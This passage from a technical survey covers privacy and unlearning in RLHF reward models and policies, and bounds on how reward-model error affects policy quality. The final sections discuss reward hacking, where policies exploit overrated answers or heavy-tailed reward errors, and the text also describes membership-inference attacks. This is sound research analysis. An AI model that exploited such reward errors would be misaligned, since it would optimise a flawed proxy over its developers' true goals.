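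| User | Everything one person contributed | Facts about people in general |

If a user mentions in a prompt that they have Parkinson's disease, label privacy would hide which answer they preferred but not the diagnosis. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) justify protecting only labels on the grounds that the prompts come from collections that are already public. That is reasonable for hired annotators who rate public prompts, but not for users who rate answers in their own conversations.

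Group privacy turns a guarantee for one record into a weaker guarantee for a user. If a user's records change one at a time, each change multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so m changes multiply it by at most e^(mε). At ε = 1 per record, a user with 50 records has a guarantee of ε = 50, which allows a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ and gives no meaningful protection. A positive δ weakens the guarantee further, because the total δ for m records is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε)). With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the total exceeds 1 at the thirteenth record, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

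To give a user with fifty comparisons ε = 1, each comparison would need ε = 0.02. Randomized response, a simple way to protect a label, flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before training. At ε = 0.02 that probability is 49.5 percent, so the labels are almost random. For n users with m comparisons each, Zhang and colleagues bound the error in the weights of a linear reward model under this method by roughly d√m/(ε√n), where d is the number of features and ε is the user-level value. The bound gets worse as each user contributes more data, and at ε = 1, going from one comparison per user to fifty multiplies it by about 6.5.

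Zhang and colleagues' own method averages the gradients from all of a user's comparisons, removes outliers and then adds noise. Averages over many comparisons tend to be similar from user to user, so hiding one person takes less noise. The error is on the order of d√d/(εn√m), which shrinks as users contribute more comparisons. This rate must describe only the error due to privacy, because they also prove that every method has a worst-case error of at least order d/√(nm).

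### What label privacy costs

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where each person contributes a label that even the developer must not see. Randomized response flips some labels before the developer receives them. For ε up to 1, the policy then falls short of the best value of the KL-regularized objective by at most the order of 1/((e^ε − 1)²n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's lower bound depends on n and ε in the same way once n is large enough. The upper bound also grows in proportion to 1/β and assumes that the reference policy's answers cover those of the best policy.

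Randomized response multiplies the effective number of comparisons by ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))². Wu, Thareja and colleagues tested their method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 38,821 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The table shows that calculation alongside their results.

| ε | Labels left unflipped | Equivalent number of true labels | Win rate of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 97 | 0.530 |
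| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2,300 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 22,500 | 0.607 |

The fine-tuned model had a win rate of 0.538 before policy training, so at ε = 0.1 the policy learned nothing useful. DPO without privacy reached 0.704. There was no run of the private method without noise, so the gap between its 0.607 and DPO's 0.704 reflects both the loss from adding noise and the difference between the two methods.

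The experiment may also have leaked private labels through fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data had 38,821 prompts with preferred answers, the same number as the training comparisons, and the numbers of held-out examples also match. The preferred answers are therefore probably the chosen answers from those comparisons. If so, the reference policy learned from people's true choices without any noise, and the label guarantee does not extend to the finished policy.

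For repeated rounds of feedback, Wu, Thareja and colleagues prove a bound on the total shortfall over T rounds that grows only with log T and, for small ε, with 1/(e^ε − 1)². Each label receives its noise once, so later rounds can reuse it without further privacy loss. The privacy guarantee still covers only single labels. They did not test the algorithm that achieves this bound because it requires too much computation to run in practice.

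### Training without a learned reward model

When a program checks answers against known solutions, there is no learned reward model to make private. The problems and solutions may still be confidential, as with exam questions or support tickets, even if the program is public. Training exposes the policy directly to each problem, and researchers have looked for traces of this exposure.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compared a trained policy with the same model before reinforcement learning. They drew eight answers to each mathematics problem from both models and measured how the success rate and the probabilities of the answers changed. A classifier then guessed from these changes which problems had been in the training set. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random training problem higher than a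 random unused one, was 0.71 and 0.75 for two Qwen models trained with GRPO, and 0.83 and 0.82 for the same models trained with DAPO, a variant without a KL penalty. Pure guessing would give 0.5, and older attacks based on the likelihood of fixed texts mostly scored below 0.6.

On problems where training changed the success rate, the attack's AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94. It was close to 0.5 when the model could already solve the problem every time. A stronger KL penalty made little difference, except in one case where the policy also stopped learning. These figures are close to a best case for the attacker, who had the weights of both models and labelled examples from the same source as the training problems. The full training runs also lasted 60 passes over the data, and early in training the attack did no better than chance.

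The case study in *From Representation to Readout* (2026) used much less exposure. It placed 64 known problems among 640 GRPO training prompts and tested the policy after the equivalent of one and two passes of supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning left a far stronger trace than GRPO, and likelihood-based attacks found little after GRPO. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who also found weak signals early in training and with likelihood-based attacks.

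Reinforcement learning can also expose data that the starting model had already memorized. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used GRPO to train three models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal information. They tested the models on 200 real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. The share they recovered from DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 15.5 to 37 percent after training. Invented addresses never appeared, so the model was recalling real ones rather than guessing better. They compared each starting model with its best checkpoint, so the increase may be larger than a typical checkpoint would show. Even a perfect privacy proof for the 1,052 questions would not have covered the addresses, because they were not part of that training data.

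### Privacy for each training prompt

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues gave what they believe is the first differential privacy guarantee for GRPO. The unit of privacy is one problem with its reference solution, and all the answers the policy writes to that problem during training belong to the same record.

The obvious approach would be to clip the gradient of each answer to a length C, as DP-SGD does with ordinary examples. With eight answers per problem, removing one problem would then remove eight clipped gradients, so hiding it would take eight times as much noise. Their method, DP-GRPO, clips once per problem:

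1. Include each problem in the current round at random, with a fixed probability.
2. Draw eight answers to each included problem, check them, and compute their advantages within the group.
3. Combine the eight answers into one gradient and clip it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients of all included problems, add Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and update the weights.

One problem can now change the sum by at most C, however many answers the policy writes. The proof requires that a problem's advantages not depend on other problems, so normalizing rewards across a batch would break it. The guarantee holds against anyone who inspects the weights from every round. Its ε applies to adding or removing one problem, and replacing one problem with another doubles it to 2ε.

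The experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters at ε = 8. In the control runs, Zhao and colleagues kept the noise but set all advantages to zero, so the policy could not learn from the rewards.

| Accuracy | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| Change in control runs | −0.1 points | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Change with DP-GRPO | +2.5 points | +3.6 points | +4.7 points |
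| Change with GRPO, no privacy | +3.0 points | +4.0 points | +10.5 points |

The private policy kept 85 and 90 percent of the gain on the two mathematics benchmarks, though the runs without privacy used different settings and only one random seed. About half of the gain on MATH came from putting answers in the required format. On CommonsenseQA, where there was more to learn, the private policy lost more than half of the gain.

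The guarantee at ε = 8 is weak. If an attack wrongly flags one unused problem in 1,000, the definition allows it to detect up to 99.97 percent of the training problems, although a more detailed analysis of the same noise might give a lower limit. Liu and colleagues' attack detected between 7 and 15 percent at that rate of false alarms, so the guarantee does not rule it out. At ε = 1, the limit would be about 0.3 percent. In earlier runs on MATH, the noise needed for ε = 1 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points compared with ε = 8, so a much stronger guarantee may be practical on that task.

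Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried a membership attack on the private policy. Their private runs made fewer than two passes over the problems on average, so an attack might find little even without the noise. Group privacy also applies here, so a person who contributed two of the problems has a guarantee of only ε = 16.

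## Deleting training data from a reward model after the policy has been trained

People may ask a developer to delete their data long after a reward model has been trained on their comparisons and a policy has been trained with that reward model. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to erasure. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes 2020 draft guidance in which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that erasure may not be possible without retraining or deleting the model. How the right applies to trained models is still under debate, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

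Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular records from a trained model, ideally with less computation than retraining. An unlearning algorithm replaces only the model it is given, so running it on a reward model leaves every policy trained on the old reward model unchanged.

### What an unlearning certificate promises

Let A be a training procedure, D the full dataset and F the records to delete. The unlearning algorithm U receives the trained model A(D) and a request to delete F. Unlearning is exact if U's output has the same probability distribution as A(D ∖ F), the model produced by training without F. The definition compares distributions because training is random, so two runs on the same data usually end at different weights. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) state this definition for a single record in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*.

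Certified unlearning allows a small difference. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, require that for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(F, A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[U(∅, A(D ∖ F)) ∈ S] + δ,

and that the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. On the right-hand side, the developer trains without F and then runs the unlearning algorithm with nothing to delete. If ε = 0.1 and δ is negligible, seeing the new model changes an observer's odds that the developer ever trained on F by at most about 11 percent.

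The certificate protects only the deleted records and doesn't rule out particular outputs. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spider-Man might still produce something that looks like him.

Retraining is always exact. Cheaper methods work best for simple reward models such as Cho and Sun's weighted sum of frozen features. With a squared penalty on the weights, the training loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual two steps. The developer first estimates the retrained weights with one Newton step,

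θ_new = θ − H⁻¹g,

where g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The developer then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (Δ/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where Δ is an upper bound on the distance between the estimate and the true retrained weights.

For strongly convex losses, Δ shrinks with the square of the fraction of the data deleted, so deleting a few examples requires little noise. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to developers who no longer have the original data. It uses a similar dataset instead, and the noise grows with the difference between the two datasets.

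Deletion is much harder to certify for deep reward models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to C during training, so even without a Newton step, the original weights are within 2C of the retrained ones. Where the loss is not convex, their basic bound on the error of the Newton step is larger than 2C. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each weight would then be more than nine times the length limit for the whole vector. A developer who wants a strong certificate for a deep reward model may have to retrain it.

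### Three policies after one deletion

In the earlier example with 101 voters, A's reward was its lead of one vote and B's was zero. With even reference odds and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.99995. Suppose one of A's voters now asks the developer to delete their vote. The developer subtracts it, which is exact unlearning, and A's lead falls to zero. The effect on the policy depends on what the developer does next.

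| Policy after the deletion | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Old policy, left alone | 0.99995 |
| Fresh policy, trained from the reference policy on the new reward | 0.5 |
| Old policy fine-tuned on the new reward, KL penalty towards the old policy, at the optimum | 0.99995 |
| Old policy fine-tuned on the new reward, KL penalty towards the original reference policy, after 1,000 steps | 0.99995 |
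| The same run at its optimum | 0.5 |

The certificate covers only what the developer computes from the new reward model, so it does not cover the old policy, which was trained on the old one. An observer who knows the other votes and sees the old policy answer A ten times in a row can still infer the deleted vote, because a policy trained without that vote would do this only once in 1,024 attempts.

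Old copies of a model can also make a deletion easier to detect. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack that tries to identify deleted records by comparing the models from before and after unlearning. For logistic regression, the attack's AUC was 0.972 when the developer deleted one record and 0.842 when they deleted 0.2 percent of the data at once. The unlearning certificate does not cover such comparisons, because it applies only to the model after deletion.

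The unlearning guarantee carries over to a fresh policy trained with the unlearned reward model, provided that the reference policy, prompts and training settings also do not depend on the deleted records. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) prove a post-processing theorem for unlearning algorithms that keep no information about the data except the model. Any further computation on the unlearned model preserves ε and δ, for the same reason as in differential privacy.

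Training a fresh policy means repeating the whole policy training run for each batch of deletions. Best-of-N avoids this because it uses the reward model to choose each answer. Once the developer swaps in the unlearned reward model, the next answer comes from the fresh policy. But a model trained to imitate best-of-N answers from before the swap would still be an old policy.

**The fine-tuned policy** is cheaper than a fresh one, but it has no guarantee. If the KL penalty ties it to the old policy, the optimum is proportional to

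π₀(y) exp((r_old(y) + r_new(y))/β),

so the old reward keeps its full effect. In the example, the new reward is the same for both answers, and the best policy is the old one.

If the penalty instead ties the policy to the original reference policy, the optimum is the fresh policy wherever training starts, but training from the old policy reaches it slowly. The gradient of the objective with respect to z, the log-odds of A over B, is p(1 − p)(margin − βz), where p is the probability of A. Under the old policy, p(1 − p) is about 1/22,000, so each step barely changes the policy. After 1,000 gradient steps of size 1, the probability of B has risen from 0.0045 percent to only 0.0048 percent. Bringing the odds below 3 to 1 takes about 25,000 steps.

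### When the starting weights stop mattering

Even when the optimal distribution is unique, the trained policy is independent of its starting point only if training reaches that distribution. Policy training stops after a fixed budget and may end far from it. If the developer publishes the weights, reaching the optimal distribution is not enough to remove that dependence, because many different sets of weights produce the same distribution, and which set training finds can depend on where it began.

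The influence of the starting point can also fade if each update brings runs from different starting points closer together. Suppose two runs use the same random batches, but one starts from the old policy and the other from a clean policy. If every step reduces the distance between their weights by 1 percent, 0.004 percent of the original distance remains after 1,000 steps, and a little noise can hide it. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares analyses of this effect. One analysis requires updates that contract distances and a loss with limited slope, and another requires a smooth, strongly convex loss. Language-model training does not satisfy either set of conditions in general, and an update can push the two runs further apart.

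Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, say plainly that ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data provides no formal guarantee. Their method works without assumptions about the loss. It clips the starting weights to length C₀ and every gradient to length C₁, and adds Gaussian noise at each step. After T steps with learning rate γ, the certificate holds if the noise has variance

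σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

Koloskova and colleagues study supervised training, but their argument also seems to apply to policy gradients computed with an exactly unlearned reward model. The obstacle is the amount of noise required. At ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of at least 0.1 C₀. For a policy with 102,400 trainable weights, the size of Cho and Sun's baselines, each step's noise vector would be more than 30 times as long as the vector of clipped starting weights. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice, so the real requirement is lower.

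A second version of their theorem adds weight decay, which makes the influence of the starting point shrink exponentially. It requires the decay to reduce each weight by more than half at every step. After ten steps, less than 0.1 percent of each starting weight remains, so the developer has little reason to start from the old policy.

Testing the fine-tuned policy's answers can't replace a proof. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small language models, applied common unlearning methods, and compared the results with models retrained without those facts. Some unlearned models looked adequate on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, their log-likelihood for the supposedly forgotten facts was still 2.82 higher than for facts they had never learned, which makes the forgotten facts about 17 times as likely. Yang and Yeung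 also built models that only lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount, and these passed every output-based test in 12 of 45 cases. The experiments concern facts rather than preferences, but a developer would face the same problem in testing whether a policy has forgotten a comparison.

### Reward unlearning to improve answers

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, December 2025) combines reward unlearning with policy fine-tuning to correct bad answers. In one example, a user asks what to wear to a coffee shop interview, and the policy suggests leggings. The method traces this advice to a training comparison about comfortable trousers, in which the preferred answer recommended leggings.

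The method starts with the policy's answers to 500 validation prompts. A separate reward model, with a threshold based on human judgement, marked about a quarter of them as unsatisfactory. For each bad answer, the method searches for nearby comparisons whose features, in a weighted average, reproduce those of the answer as closely as possible. For one model, OPT-1.3B, it selected 1,073 of 44,800 comparisons. Two phases follow:

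1. **Reward unlearning.** Gradient steps make the selected human choices less probable under the reward model, reversing the direction of ordinary training.
2. **Policy fine-tuning.** Starting from the old policy, training raises the new reward on prompts with bad answers. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the old one on the other validation prompts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested two models on dialogue and two on summarization, each with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of the supervised model, and the win rate rose by 4 to 13 percentage points in all eight cases. With PPO on dialogue, OPT-1.3B's win rate rose from 68.0 to 78.5 percent.

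Liu, Xu and colleagues do not, however, prove deletion or compare the result with a retrained model. Both phases can leave traces of the selected comparisons. The log-probability of a choice has no lower limit, so if phase 1 continues for long enough, the reward model learns to prefer the rejected answer instead of forgetting the comparison. In phase 2, the penalty preserves the old policy's behaviour on most prompts, including anything it learned there from the selected comparisons. This is deliberate, because a comparison that misleads the policy on one prompt may help on another, which is one reason they give for not retraining without it.

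Unlearning does not even reliably improve answers. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that unlearning bad examples helped when a large share of their tokens had low rewards, but mostly did harm when that share was small.

### Proving deletion for a model and its downstream task

*Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks* (Wei, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves a deletion guarantee for a pair of models in which the second builds on the first. The first is a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. A developer trains its topic matrix T on a large collection of documents, then fits a small classifier with weights w on top of it.

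If the developer publishes T and w separately, the influence of the deleted documents must be removed from both. The algorithm unlearns the documents from T and then refits w. The certificate for T also covers w, because post-processing preserves it. Training a fresh policy corresponds to this case. If the developer publishes only the product Tw, the algorithm can leave T unchanged. It estimates what the product would have been without the deleted documents, adjusts w to match, and adds noise.

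The second approach allows more deletions before accuracy suffers. For m documents, r topics and n words, it allows on the order of mq/(r√(nr)) deletions, where q is the frequency of the rarest topic that the classifier uses. The topic matrix itself allows on the order of m/(r²√(nr)). With 100 topics and q = 0.05, the first number is five times the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result also shows that a published product can have a certificate while the unpublished base still contains the deleted data. By the same logic, if the reward model stays private, what matters to outside observers is whether the policy is free of the deleted data's influence.

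The proof depends on assumptions that do not hold for language models. Every topic must have an anchor word that occurs in no other topic, the classifier's loss must be strongly convex, and the developer must keep certain statistics about the documents. A simple formula, here a matrix multiplication, must also link the base to the product.

The KL-regularized optimum has a comparable formula. Changing the reward from r_old to r_new multiplies the optimal probability of each answer by exp((r_new − r_old)/β), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. A developer could fine-tune the old policy with r_new − r_old as the reward and the old policy as the reference, and the optimum would be exactly the fresh policy. In the voting example, the difference is −1 for A, which turns odds of 22,000 to 1 into even odds. The method requires both the old training run and the new one to reach their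 optima, and there is no proof that either does in ordinary language-model training.

### What a private reward model already covers

If the developer trained the reward model with differential privacy, the old policy may need no change. Zhang, Dong and colleagues state that a differentially private training procedure already gives certified unlearning with the same ε and δ. The trained model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never trained on the deleted record, so the unlearning algorithm can return it unchanged. If the preference data reached the policy only through the reward model, the post-processing property of differential privacy extends this certificate to the old policy, and the developer can delete the stored record and keep both models.

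This works for a few deletions, but under group privacy the guarantee weakens with each additional deletion, as the table shows for a reward model with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per record.

| Deleted records | Total ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00016 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 93 | 9.3 | Above 1, so no guarantee |

Accounting methods designed for Gaussian noise can give better totals, but there is a limit to what any method can achieve if it keeps only the trained model. For convex losses with a slope of at most 1, Huang and Canonne prove that the largest possible number of deletions is of the order of

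nεα/√(d log(1/δ)),

where n is the number of records, d the number of weights and α the loss in quality that the developer accepts. With the 32,000 comparisons and 2,049 weights of Cho and Sun's experiment, and with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and α = 0.1, this comes to about 21 records, apart from a constant factor. Sekhari and colleagues showed that unlearning algorithms that store extra information about the training data can handle more deletions. The stored information is then another thing that could leak.

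The guarantee from active unlearning also weakens with each batch of deletion requests. Huang and Canonne show that handling k batches in sequence, each with parameter ε, gives a guarantee with a total parameter of kε, provided that the algorithm leaves the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Retraining the reward model resets the total, but the old policy then needs replacing too.

### Requests that depend on the published model

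Many unlearning proofs assume that people choose what to delete without looking at the model, but someone may ask for deletion because of what a model revealed about them. Gupta and colleagues call such requests adaptive. Users normally see the policy rather than the reward model, but the policy can reveal random choices made during reward training, so deletion requests can still depend on those choices.

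SISA, a popular method, splits the data randomly into shards, trains a model on each shard and combines the models' votes. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contains it. This deletion is exact when requests do not depend on the published model, but Gupta and colleagues show how it can fail when they do.

Suppose the data contain two copies of every example and are split into three shards, and each shard's model gets right only the examples in that shard. The majority vote is correct when the two copies land in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If everyone whose example the vote gets right then asks for deletion, the vote will be wrong on every remaining example. Full retraining would reshuffle the data and again get about two-thirds right, so the two results are easy to tell apart. The attack also worked on neural networks trained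 on three image datasets, although adding modest privacy noise during training stopped it.

Gupta and colleagues propose publishing only results that are differentially private with respect to the random choices made in training. A certificate for fixed requests then extends to adaptive ones, though they say the constants are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. Some methods are already safe against adaptive requests, including those that draw all their random numbers after the request arrives, such as a Newton step with fresh noise on a strongly convex reward model.

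*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that even full retraining can reveal a deleted record. In its example, the model is the sum of its data. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. Retraining gives 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so anyone who knows how people react can tell whether the deleted data contained −1 or 1.

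When deletion requests depend on earlier releases, the choice of which records remain can carry information about the deleted ones. Chourasia and Shah therefore require differential privacy for the remaining records as well, and prove that this extends a deletion guarantee for requests fixed in advance to adaptive requests. They also rule out internal states that depend on deleted records, because later releases can leak information from them. An old policy that a developer keeps as the starting point for future training is such a state.

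Definitions of data deletion that ignore adaptive requests are still popular, as Cianfarani and Cohen noted in October 2026. In one of their examples, a company lets people query a model, processes all deletion requests together and then publishes the weights. Bob does not ask for deletion, because the first model does not reproduce his data. Other people's deletions change the model, and the published version reproduces his data. A new request from Bob cannot change any copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

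## Bounds on reward error, worst-case and average

Differential privacy and certified unlearning can hold for a reward model whose scores are useless. To say anything about the quality of the policy's answers, a developer needs a certificate about the scores themselves. Suppose every answer has a true reward r* and the reward model scores it r̂, so the error is r̂ − r*. A certificate can bound this error on every answer or only on average.

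### When every score is within e of the truth

Suppose that the error lies between −e and e for every answer. Write J*(π) for the KL-regularized value of a policy under the true reward, and Ĵ(π) for its value under the learned reward. The KL penalty is the same in both, so they differ only by the policy's average error, which is at most e in size. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the learned reward. Then

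J*(π*) − J*(π̂) = [J*(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂)] ≤ e + 0 + e.

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The policy trained on the learned reward therefore loses at most 2e in true value. Zhao, Ye and colleagues review this decomposition in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) before deriving a sharper one.

The bound does not contain β, so it holds however strong the optimization is, even without a KL penalty. If training stops t short of the best value under the learned reward, the loss is at most 2e + t. Similarly, the answer that best-of-N returns has a true reward within 2e of the best among the N draws.

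The factor of two is necessary. Suppose answer A has a true reward 0.2 higher than answer B, and the reward model underrates A and overrates B by slightly more than 0.1 each. The model then ranks B first, and at a small β the policy almost always chooses B and loses nearly 0.2 in true reward. Errors of the same size and direction on both answers would have done no harm, because the policy depends only on the difference between their rewards.

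A strong KL penalty allows a tighter bound. The inequality behind Cho and Sun's quality bound, which Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove, limits the loss to at most the mean squared error divided by β. If no error exceeds e, the loss is therefore at most e²/β. For e = 0.1 and β = 1, this bound is 0.01, compared with 0.2 from the first bound. With the same e, the first bound is smaller when β is below 0.05.

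Both bounds concern average value, and a policy with nearly the best value can still behave differently from the best policy. A reward error of up to e can change the probability of a single answer by a factor of up to exp(2e/β). At e = 0.1 and β = 0.04, a rare harmful answer could be up to about 148 times as common as under π*.

The hard part is proving that the error is at most e everywhere. Testing samples cannot prove this, because a language model can write far more answers than anyone can test. Robustness certificates don't prove it either, because they only limit how much a score changes when the input changes slightly, and a stable score can still be wrong.

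### When the error is small on average

Let P be the distribution of prompts and answers on which a developer tests the reward model, and Q the distribution that the trained policy produces. To get the policy's average error from P, one weights each error by the ratio Q/P. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

|average error under Q| ≤ √(E_P[(Q/P)²]) × √(E_P[(r̂ − r*)²]).

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the test distribution. The first is the coverage factor, C = √(1 + χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (Q/P − 1)² under P. C is 1 when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the test answers.

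By Jensen's inequality, C is at least exp(KL(Q ‖ P)/2), so it grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence. C is at least 2.7 at a divergence of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and at least 148 at 10 nats. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the bound is uninformative once the divergence passes 4.6 nats. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the probability of every answer under the KL-regularized optimum is within a factor of exp(R/β) of its reference probability. C is then at most exp(R/(2β)) if P consists of the reference policy's answers to the same prompts.

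Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, build this inequality into a guarantee for a realistic evaluation. A developer has n prompts, draws K answers to each from the policy, and averages their learned rewards minus the KL penalty. To estimate the penalty, the developer computes ℓ = log(π/π₀) for each answer and clips it to the range from −τ to τ, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate. For rewards between 0 and 1, the result differs from the policy's true value by at most

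(1 + 2βτ)(√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))) + C × (root-mean-square error) + β × (average amount clipped from ℓ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is sampling error. With 1,000 prompts, eight answers to each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.13. The second term comes from the reward model, and with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and C = 5 it is 0.5. Evaluating on more prompts shrinks only the first term.

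This version applies to a policy chosen before the evaluation. Tang and colleagues also cover the case where a developer uses the evaluation to choose among M checkpoints. That case adds log M inside the square roots and changes log(4/δ) to log(8/δ). With 100 checkpoints, the sampling error in the example rises from 0.13 to 0.19.

Prompts can also differ from the test data. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers. If 1 percent of the labelled prompts are about code but half of users' prompts are, the factor for prompts is 5.0 even before policy training changes any answers.

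The theorem takes the root-mean-square error as given, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot observe it directly from pairwise comparisons. The theorem also bounds the gap between the measured and true values of the same policy. Bounding the loss relative to the best policy π* requires the reward model to be accurate on the answers π* would give as well. The loss is then at most the root-mean-square error times the sum of the two policies' coverage factors.

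### One overrated answer in 10,000

Suppose the reward model again overrates an answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times, but by 10 points instead of 1. All answers have the same true reward, and all other scores are exact. The KL-regularized optimum depends only on the error divided by β, so the optimal policy now gives the overrated answer 69 percent of the time at β = 1, as it did at β = 0.1 with the smaller error. The mean error under the reference policy is 0.001, and the root-mean-square error is 0.1. The table compares the bound with the actual error.

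| β | Probability of the overrated answer | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage factor C | Bound on the average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.0008 | 1.002 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 69% | 5.7 | 69 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 9.2 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The policy rarely gives the overrated answer at β = 2 but usually gives it at β = 1. The bound is almost exact at β = 1 because the policy has shifted to the answer with the reward error, so the large coverage factor does not come from a loose proof. The mean or root-mean-square error alone is not enough to rule out this outcome.

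Testing would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 reference answers misses the overrated one 90 percent of the time.

Best-of-N is much less exposed because it does not depend on the size of the error. At N = 10,000, it returns the overrated answer only 63 percent of the time. If no two answers tie, its coverage factor relative to the reference policy is at most N/√(2N − 1), or 2.9 for best-of-16. An average-case certificate on the reference policy's answers therefore carries through to best-of-N with a modest, known loss when N is small.

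### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

In the example, the policy had to move several nats before the overrated answer took over. With some kinds of error, a policy can reach any learned reward with almost no KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

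If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. Raising the reference policy's probability of a score above some large t to c/t produces such a policy. This adds at least about c to the average learned reward. If q is the reference probability of a score above t, the KL divergence is about (c/t) log((c/t)/q).

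Let c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. If the tail is heavy, with q = 1/t², the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.00015 nats. If the tail is light, with q = exp(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats, and a larger t does not reduce it. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999 percent of the time. If V is light-tailed, the true reward therefore hardly changes, while the learned reward can be arbitrarily high.

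For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward of the KL-regularized optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result requires the true reward V to have no upper bound and the error X to be independent of V. Their result for heavy-tailed errors does not require independence.

Independence between the error X and the true reward V is a strong assumption. If X = −2V, the error is as light-tailed as the true reward, but the learned reward equals −V, so training favors the answers with the lowest true reward. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers violates it whenever length is related to quality. Evidence that the error is light-tailed therefore does not guarantee a good policy on its own.

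They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

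The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training usually finds them. Bounding the reward rules out this failure but not the one in the previous example, where no reward was above 10.

### Why almost every learned reward can be hacked

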